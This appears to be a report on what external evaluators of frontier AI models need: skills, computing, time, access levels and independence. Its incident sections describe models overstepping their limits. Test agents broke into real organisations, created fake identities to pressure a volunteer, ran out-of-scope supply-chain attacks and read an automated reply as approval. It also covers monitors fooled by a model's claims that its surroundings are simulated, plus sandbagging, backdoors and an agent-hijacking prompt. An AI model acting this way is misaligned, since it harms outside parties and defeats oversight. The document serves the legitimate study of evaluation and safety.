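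Outsiders can see some of these triggers, such as a public launch. They usually cannot see that a company has begun using a stronger model internally or has left a new kind of test unmonitored. An expiry condition that depends on these hidden events works only if the company agrees in advance to tell the evaluator when they happen.

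## The skills, staff, computing and time evaluators need

If a conclusion about a model or a company holds for only a few months, evaluators have to repeat the work, often on the developer's timetable. Each round takes a lot of computing, time to study the results, and people with several kinds of expertise. A shortage of any of these can lead to a wrong conclusion. In 2026, mistakes in setting up tests also let models break into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

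### What each part of the work requires

Getting a model's best performance is mostly machine-learning engineering. An engineer has to write the scaffold, adjust prompts and settings, and notice when a low score comes from the software rather than the model, as happened when a scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. The engineer also has to check that the model is running properly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a company hosting a model may run a compressed version or limit how much text the model can take in, and that this rarely shows in overall scores. Evaluators can check for this by running a few tasks first and comparing the results with published scores.

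Engineers also need separate tasks for tuning a set-up and for the final test. The Network suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test as a starting point. If an evaluator with 200 tasks keeps a quarter for the final test, the score depends on 50 tasks. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% interval is about ±14 percentage points, compared with ±7 if all 200 were used.

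Writing and grading those tasks takes people who know the subject, and even the engineers who first checked SWE-bench Verified missed many faults. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar problem with a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Language models can do much of the grading, but the Network advises checking them against human judgements on a representative sample, which takes an expert's time in biology or security.

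An evaluator also needs to know enough statistics to avoid reading too much into a single run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a research model that broke into a real company's system during a test, recognised that the target was real, and stopped. The model was the newest of the three involved, and Anthropic wrote that its decision to stop was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it needed more tests to be confident. When Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from different points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack, and Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck.

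Uplift studies need people who can run something like a clinical trial. They have to recruit and supervise participants and predict how well beginners will do. Hong and colleagues expected too high a success rate, so their laboratory trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. A more cautious plan would have required many more participants.

Reading the records of AI agents has become a specialised job too. NIST, the American standards institute, notes that an agent able to run code has many ways to pass a test without doing the task. Evaluators look for this by reading what the agent did, but there is far too much to read. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which models had entered real systems. The search missed a set of records that included a fourth incident. Anthropic then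 widened the search to 481 million records. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

Reading a random sample would hardly have helped, because only six of the first 141,006 runs involved a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one. Automated monitors also have weaknesses. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the security company that built the tests, explains that existing monitors flag most of the legitimate attacks in a hacking exercise. Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor classed its actions as harmless.

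### Tests that reached real organisations

Hacking tests require a secure environment, and building one is a separate skill. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped their sandbox. In the other cases that developers and AISI disclosed in 2026, the models used an internet connection that was already open.

Anthropic's three incidents dated back to April, and all happened in tests that Irregular had built. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In another run, a model published malicious software in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before its disclosure, and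 neither had noticed anything.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Meta blamed its evaluator for misconfiguring a test of a Muse Spark model. Google confirmed a similar case on 18 September. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it identified them as real. Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, about seven weeks before Google publicly confirmed its case.

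Irregular checked that its fictional company name did not belong to a real business, but the check missed a little-known website. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, so an outsider cannot tell from the two accounts how many tests were faulty.

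AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as was standard in its cyber tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

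These numbers are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused the public messages and accounts it left, so the runs were not independent. The faulty instructions may also have contributed to the misbehavior, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

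AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. Anthropic likewise concluded that live monitoring of the logs and careful checks of every internet connection would have helped it find its problem sooner.

Evaluators disagree about how much the models are to blame. Irregular wrote that its incident showed nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour, because the target was easy to break into and the models took it for part of the exercise. Anthropic's July account was similar, but the company now says that its models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it more obvious that the model was on the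 real internet, its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulated version of that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to how they would act on real systems. The evidence from the original incident is stronger, and Anthropic seems right to have withdrawn its first explanation. Anthropic also admits that it saw no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its testing before release.

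Disconnecting every test from the internet would prevent most such accidents, but Irregular argues that this would make some tests unrealistic, since real attackers use the internet. AISI is instead building network controls that allow some connections and block others, and it will no longer grant open access by default. Anthropic thinks that telling the model which systems were off limits might have been enough in its case. That would take little effort, but AISI advises that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within bounds. Evaluators who take that advice need network engineers and someone on duty with the authority to stop a test.

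### A worked budget

The following budget uses invented quantities and prices as an illustration. It covers a capability evaluation with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and 2 million tokens per attempt. The evaluator tries five elicitation set-ups, such as different scaffolds. Skilled people also do 30 of the tasks so that the evaluator can compare the model with them.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
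|---|---|---|
| One set-up | 200 × 10 × 2 million = 4 billion tokens, at $5 per million | $20,000 |
| All five set-ups | 5 × $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Human baselines | 30 tasks × 8 hours × 3 people × $100 an hour | $72,000 |
| Total | $100,000 + $72,000 | $172,000 |

The evaluator could reduce the computing cost from $100,000 to $80,000 by trying all five set-ups on 150 tuning tasks and running only the best one on the other 50. The final score would then depend on just those 50 tasks, however.

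The total leaves out salaries for writing the tasks, building the set-ups and checking the results. Checking alone could cost as much as everything in the table. Five set-ups produce 10,000 records, and paying an expert $100 an hour to spend ten minutes on each would cost about $167,000. A record may run to hundreds of thousands of words, so ten minutes is a short time to check one.

Published costs suggest that the computing estimate is realistic for some tests and much too low for others. AISI's cybersecurity runs cost about $10 each on average with a cap of 50 million tokens. At that rate, 2,000 runs would cost $20,000, the same as one set-up in the table, even though AISI's cap is 25 times larger. Many runs probably stop well before the cap, and providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed. But ARC Prize's 12 tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $357,000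 in total.

Experts and participants can cost far more than computing. METR's estimates for biology question sets and the laboratory trial ranged from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Evaluators can spread the cost of a question set over many models, as long as the questions stay secret and hard enough, but they have to repeat a human trial for each new generation of models.

Computing could become the larger expense as models take on week-long tasks, which can use billions of tokens. At 1 billion tokens per attempt, one set-up in the illustration would cost $10 million. It would still cost $2.4 million at $1.20 per million tokens, roughly the most that AISI's runs would cost if they used their whole allowance. Human baselines for 30 week-long tasks would rise only fivefold, to $360,000. Cheaper tokens will offset part of the increase, but evaluators will probably have to run fewer tasks or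 attempts, and so accept wider error bars.

### Days instead of weeks

Extra funding doesn't give evaluators more time with a model if the developer won't allow it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though elsewhere it says one week. Both figures are far below the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most model evaluations. Commercial evaluators may have even less time. Irregular, for example, typically has about 48 to 72 hours for a job that involves at least thousands of simulations.

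More computers help only up to a point. An evaluator can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but has to start again after finding and correcting a fault in the set-up. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. With runs that long, five days allow at most three to 12 consecutive rounds, even if the team spends no time reading the results between them.

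Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, using basic prompts and existing tests. They rarely have time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat failed runs. If they find a danger in that time, it can still justify delaying a release, but finding none offers little reassurance that the model is safe.

Rate limits, which restrict how much a customer can use a model in a given period, can make a short deadline harder to meet. Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may prevent evaluators who have only public access from collecting enough data for a statistically significant result. An evaluator would have to use about 2.8 million tokens a minute, day and night, to get through the illustrative budget of 20 billion tokens in five days.

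The model may also change during testing. A hosting company can alter the model's configuration without telling anyone, and the developer may still be training it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of longer evaluations, since the version that outsiders receive 20 business days before release may differ considerably from the one that customers get. Evaluators can detect large changes by repeating a small set of tasks throughout the test, but with only 50 tasks, a drop of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

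Longer evaluations also take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. Investigators have received more time when no launch was waiting. Anthropic has agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to employees and to records from outside the period in question. Those eight weeks are for studying seven runs and their background, while evaluators have had less than a week to test a whole model.

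### Choosing what to do with a small team

Some important evaluations have depended on very few people. Four worked on the laboratory trial, three outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and one METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring. If one of them had been unavailable, the evaluator might have had no one with the same skills to take over.

METR's hiring in the spring of 2026 shows how varied those skills are. It recruited researchers from leading doctoral programmes, gave permanent jobs to contractors who maintained its computing systems, and hired policy and operations staff, including an experienced chief operating officer. METR also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at scale, which at least one government unit now uses. With shared software, new evaluators don't each have to hire engineers to build the same thing.

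AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security for evaluators short of time, computing, access or expertise. The advice is to first establish which decision the evaluation will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. Evaluators should then start with light tests, investigate further if those suggest there is something to find, and state the limitations in their report.

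In the illustrative budget, a light test might run 20 tasks three times each, at a cost of $600. If the model solved several dangerous tasks, the evaluator could recommend safeguards without spending the other $171,400. If it solved none, the test would be too light to justify stopping. The French advice therefore works best when evaluators also decide beforehand how much effort they must put into getting a model to solve the tasks before they report that it failed.

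AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the International Network agree that evaluators need quality checks, such as analysing transcripts, even when resources are limited. The members did not settle what else evaluators should prioritise. That question is still open in the Network's later guidance, as is whether versions of evaluations that use less computing count as good practice.

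Evaluators can also pool their expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of leading AI companies need deep knowledge of evaluation, safety, security and governance, and that organisations without all of these should subcontract or form consortia. It also calls for the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. Several of its authors work for evaluators that could benefit from this growth, but the shortage it describes is real. Dividing the work also has risks. Anthropic and Irregular each had relevant expertise, but a misunderstanding between them left the internet connection open.

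### Developers testing each other's models

Many of the people with the scarcest skills already work for AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made use of this in June and early July 2025 by testing each other's public models with their own internal evaluations of misaligned behaviour, and both published their results that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise.

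Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside their models that would have interfered with the tests. In the most labour-intensive part, a version of Claude invented unusual situations and held thousands of long simulated conversations with the models. Another Claude model scored the results, and researchers read some of the conversations.

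GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most of the tests, which makes it less likely that Anthropic chose tests that favored its own models. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users.

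The exchange used tools that would have taken a new evaluator a long time to build, but they did not fit the other company's models perfectly. Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model was incompatible with the interface that Anthropic's software supported best. It also had to omit tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. It ran its own models without extended thinking, a setting that lets them reason at length before answering. The scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, so Bowman and colleagues say the scores' absolute values mean nothing. They looked for broad differences between the models rather than a precise ranking.

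Anthropic says it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models helped it improve its tools. The companies showed each other their findings before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. But all the models were already public, so the exchange could not influence the decision to release them. The exchange also covered only a selection of tests related to misalignment. A small developer without a comparable research team would have had little to offer in return.

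## Access to the model and to information about it

Evaluators can run only the tests their access allows. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, its researchers had the skills and software they needed but had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

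### What evaluators can do with the model

Some evaluators get no access before release and have to test the public product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and customers are already using the model by the time evaluators find a danger.

With *black-box access*, evaluators can send prompts and read outputs but cannot see inside the model. How much they learn depends on which version the developer provides. A "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, prevents them from mistaking a refusal for an inability. With checkpoints from different stages of training, they can find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared.

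Evaluators who can switch off the filters around a model can also measure how many harmful requests the model refuses by itself and how many only the filters stop. Suppose two systems each block 99 of 100 harmful requests. In the first, the model refuses 95 and the filters stop four more, while in the second, the model refuses only ten and the filters stop another 89. Both systems get the same score, but an attacker who gets around the filters would receive five harmful answers from the first and 90 from the second.

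A developer may also let evaluators read the model's raw chain of thought. This can help them tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is deliberately not doing it. The chain of thought is less reliable evidence with a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can control what it writes there.

*Grey-box access* adds some internal quantities and the ability to train the model on the evaluator's own data. The most useful quantities for statistics are token probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then usually picks one partly at random. Black-box evaluators see only the pick, so their scores include some luck. For a test with one sampled answer per question,

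variance of the score = (variance of p + average of p(1 − p)) / n

Here p is the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and n is the number of questions. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from randomness in sampling the model's answers. Evaluators who can read the probability of the right answer directly remove the second term. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6, so the variance falls by two-thirds, as it would if the test had three times as many questions. This works for multiple-choice questions that the model answers at once. It works less well when the model reasons first, because the probability of its answer then depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

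Token probabilities are even more useful for rare failures. Suppose a dangerous sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of a quarter, given the tokens before it. The chance that the model writes the whole sentence is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. Black-box evaluators would need about a million samples to have a good chance of seeing the sentence once. Evaluators who can get token probabilities for text they choose can calculate the sentence's probability in a single pass, though only for that exact wording.

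Other grey-box methods correct different errors. Evaluators who can change how the model picks its tokens can test more than its single most likely answer. Testing only that answer made Llama-3.1-8B look much safer than it was. Evaluators who can see a filter's score, not just whether it blocked a request, can tell a request that narrowly passed from one scored as harmless. Further training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable when customers will also be able to train the model, since the tested version would otherwise be weaker than one customers could make.

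*White-box access* lets evaluators inspect and change everything inside the model. They can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input or an internal setting would alter the output. A program can use the gradients to search for an input that produces a harmful answer, so nobody has to guess the right words. Evaluators can also alter the model's internal activity, or write their own rule for what further training should reward.

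These methods reduce the risk of missing a danger but can also exaggerate one, because an altered model may do something that no prompt could make the original do. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, such a result is best read as a warning about what the model contains. If anyone can download the model, attackers can make the same alterations and get the same behavior.

### What evaluators need to know

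Information about a model helps evaluators decide what to test and how to interpret the results. Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure about training data, how the model will run, the developer's own tests, and safeguards.

At the minimal level, a developer says which topics it left out of the training data and which potentially dangerous ones it included. At the comprehensive level, evaluators can search the data under supervision, which could show whether test answers had leaked into it. Knowing what the developer removed also helps evaluators interpret a low score. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was an effective safeguard but might not withstand fine-tuning. An evaluator who knew about such filtering would have good reason to fine-tune the model before calling it incapable.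 According to Charnock and colleagues, no leading company appeared to have gone beyond roughly the minimal level for training data as of January 2026.

Even a small disclosure about a developer's own test results can be useful. OpenAI once simply assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full reports and transcripts, METR could have checked this itself and seen whether a reassuring score came from a weak attempt or from a test with the safeguards on.

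Information about a product's design can help evaluators find faults in the software around a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse and act on a user's behalf. Early access helped the CAISI team understand how the system was built. The team later found two new vulnerabilities in the released product. Other protections at first seemed to make these useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a prompt that hijacked the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The case shows what informed outsiders can do, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether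 a team without early access would have missed the attack.

Evaluators also need to know how the developer will run the model, including its instructions, tools and filters. Brundage and colleagues warn that even small changes, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can make a favourable result misleading. They suggest using statistical "signatures" of a model's outputs to check that the version customers get is the one auditors examined.

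A company also has models that its customers never see, such as research models, versions built for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors may examine the best-behaved one and assume the rest are similar. Records of how the company uses its computing power can reveal large training runs or internal uses that it didn't mention, but Brundage and colleagues write that this kind of accounting is technically difficult. In most audits today, the auditor would have to trust what the company says about these runs and uses.

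Interviews can show whether staff follow the company's written policies. They can also show whether teams share what they know, which OpenAI's teams failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Trading depth for time

Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. With token probabilities, an evaluator needs fewer samples, and good documentation saves time spent working out how a system is set up. But a large file of internal reports is of little use to a team with three days to read it, and white-box methods usually take longer than sending prompts. Charnock and colleagues conclude that one kind of access can't really replace another. Even with full information about the training data, evaluators who see only outputs would find it very hard to detect some hidden behaviours.

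Evaluators need more time as models become able to work for longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and its median run took 42.6 hours. At that speed, evaluators could fit two runs, one after the other, into five days, or 15 into four weeks (20 business days).

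Evaluators also need access to a model after its release. If the developer withdraws the model when a successor comes out, no one can repeat the earlier tests to resolve disputed results.

### Does deeper access change the findings?

The theoretical case for giving evaluators deeper access is strong. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues that evaluators cannot cover the range of possible inputs by sampling, and that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. If the trigger is a phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible phrases, and no evaluator will find it by chance. The trigger may still leave a trace inside the model that someone with deeper access could detect.

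Experiments on openly available models support the argument. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 work by Che and colleagues on attacks that modify a model instead of only changing its prompt. Such attacks can uncover dangerous abilities that tests of inputs and outputs miss. Taylor and colleagues' auditing game had more mixed results. Further training recovered hidden skills, but inspecting the models' internal activity did not reliably identify which models were sandbagging.

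All of these experiments used models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried full white-box access on a leading company's closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues. The methods probably carry over to such models to some extent, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows what a government evaluator can find with the safeguards off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested the model before its release with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks off, in a simulation that could not affect real systems. Astra carried out a complete *supply-chain attack* (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, although these attacks were outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in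 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed supply-chain attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

The 29.2% and 6.3% figures compare two models, both tested without the filters, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of switching the safeguards off. Help Net Security reports no run with the filters on, so these figures don't show how many of the attacks the filters would have stopped. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The later network test has the same gap, because AISI disabled the safeguards there too. Measuring the effect of access requires giving the same model the same tasks with and without that access.

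The Astra test is better evidence for the value of reading a model's reasoning. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who saw only the messages might have concluded that Astra mistook the reply for approval. The reasoning makes that explanation much less convincing, although AISI cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

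### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3), which describe what a developer gives the evaluators of one model. They believe these correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company's safety and security. On both scales, each level builds on the one before.

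| Level | Access to the model | Information | Duration | Status as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | outputs and raw reasoning; checkpoints; a version without refusals; filters on or off | topics in the training data; instructions and tools; statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | at least 20 business days | best practice |
| AL2 | adds further training, sampling settings, token probabilities and filter responses | adds tool settings and detailed test methods | at least 20 business days | state of the art |
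| AL3 | adds full access to the model's internals and filters | adds contents of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | more than 20 business days | untried on closed models |
| AAL-1 | outputs, reasoning and token scores for several versions | company statements and limited internal information | a few weeks to a few months | achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2 | grey-box access to the main systems | computing records, safety documents, past incidents and staff interviews | at least months | expected by mid-2026, with investment |
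| AAL-3 | white-box access to all models | any process or decision; continuous monitoring | several years | uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | adds tamper-evident records and checks of the hardware | full access for several independent teams; unannounced inspections | continuous | uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Good access does not guarantee a well-supported conclusion. A team with AL3 access could use it badly, or examine one model thoroughly and learn nothing about the rest of the company. An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on what the company says and can rule out only glaring problems in the system under audit. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers evidence directly and can detect carelessness or selective reporting, but still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if the company is determined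 to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to the checks a treaty between the United States and China might need.

The two scales also use terms differently. Brundage and colleagues include a model's token scores in black-box access at AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count access to internal activations as grey-box, but their list for AL2 leaves it out, so an evaluator at that level could not use probes to look for test recognition that does not show in the model's output. A developer that announces "grey-box access" therefore still has to specify what it provided.

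Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. They reserve AL3 mainly for very large jumps in capability, or for cases where secure tools make this level of access safe.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate very roughly that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at higher levels. METR's report on four companies had some features of AAL-2, such as private information about incidents and internal monitoring, but METR collected its evidence in a single month.

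### What developers object to

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the position of the Forum's members, which are large developers. They accept that outsiders can bring independence and rare expertise, but they want assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, with training data and model weights protected. Assessors would also have to show that they can handle sensitive material before receiving any. The members say a model with limited safety training might help an assessment, whereas Charnock and colleagues include one in their lowest access level.

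Theft is the most serious worry, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Evaluators can also learn valuable secrets without a copy of the weights. A model calculates its scores for every possible next token from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of that list, which indicates the model's size. An evaluator with access to gradients and activations might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading companies have already had AI research stolen, though they don't attribute either theft to an evaluator.

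Information can leak by accident. An evaluator's notes on how to get around a filter would be useful to an attacker, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. The model under test can also be a risk. In April 2026, AISI put an openly available AI agent in one of its own sandboxes. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An evaluator that holds secrets from competing developers has to keep them out of reach of the agents it tests.

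A third objection is that a dishonest evaluator could misuse a model without refusals, for example to plan a real cyberattack. Honest evaluators can also cause harm. In AISI's test, agents running with the filters off acted against real people and organisations. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI promised in response to review its procedures for third-party tests, with a focus on the higher-risk ones.

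Developers also have limited staff to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and the people who understand the systems best are often busy preparing the same model for release. The Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible if the method depends on technology the company cannot share.

These are real drawbacks, and a small evaluator with weak security would be an attractive target for thieves. The demand for "the minimum information necessary" is harder to accept, because evaluators often can't know in advance what they will need. For example, the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack found after starting work that they needed more data.

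### Which safeguards work today

The simplest protection is a controlled interface. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and evaluators send requests that return only what the developer has agreed to share. Such interfaces already handle prompts and outputs for the largest models. Companies have also offered further training and token probabilities this way in the past, so most of AL2 seems practical. In principle, an interface could provide activations and gradients as well. The developer can limit and record requests, which makes it harder to reconstruct the model. However, the developer may be able to see evaluators' questions and train later models on them, and evaluators have to trust that they are testing the right model.

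On-site access also works at full scale, as METR's visits to OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Companies negotiating a merger use a similar arrangement, a "clean room" where a few named people can study confidential documents but take no part in decisions that those documents could influence. Charnock and colleagues list other ordinary precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and confidentiality agreements. These methods are slow and suit only small teams, but a company worried about sending its secrets outside could use them without waiting for new technology.

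Secure computing could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. One method uses a *secure enclave*, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The developer loads an encrypted model, the evaluator loads encrypted questions, and the chip runs a program that both have approved and releases only the agreed result. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a group that builds privacy tools, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. All parties also have to be online at the same time. *Zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a company prove that it performed a calculation without revealing the data, must become much more efficient before anyone can use them routinely on large models.

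Even a full-scale enclave would suit a fixed test with a score at the end better than an open-ended investigation. An investigator who reads a strange transcript and wants to see the one before it would have to get each new step approved, and the company may want to protect the transcripts themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. But METR found at OpenAI that AI agents reading transcripts were often unreliable, which suggests that people would still need to check samples of the originals.

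None of these tools would have prevented AISI's incident, because nobody stole or leaked anything. Disabling filters counts as black-box access (AL1), so a model can be dangerous even when an evaluator has only the lowest level of access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AL2 was unlikely to pose significant security risks. That still seems right about theft, but after the summer's incidents a developer has good reason to inspect an evaluator's sandbox before disabling the filters, even for a test that requires only sending prompts.

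Proposals to reduce the burden on staff include having the company appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and using standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every arrangement from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum, for example, has published minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess what they are supposed to judge.

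## Independence, funding and the right to publish

Suppose a company lets a skilled team read its models' private reasoning, search its records and interview its engineers, and the team reports that the risks are low. That report is weak evidence if the team could hardly have reported anything else. This can happen without anyone lying, because the company may have chosen the team, paid it, decided what it could look at, cut passages from its report and kept the power to cancel its next visit.

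Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need. They should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is very hard to achieve in full, because evaluators who work inside a company need its permission to be there.

### The embedded arrangements of late 2026

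In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both companies also signed a White House accord that includes independent assessment.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier has similar publication rights but much deeper access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. The six members of METR's team have company laptops, office space and roughly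 the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models) and Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) as the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the evaluators' side, and thezvi quotes the terms at length. A dash in the table marks an unclear term.

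| Arrangement | Scope | Size and length | Contact with employees | Publication and redaction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices | six people | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | no veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | none |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | – | – | needs Anthropic's approval | – |
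| Faculty (part of Accenture) at Anthropic | model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | – | – | early stage, with limited rights | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | six people, four months | employees OpenAI has approved | two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information | – |
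| Goodfire at OpenAI | what happens inside models during training | – | works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | will publish some findings | – |
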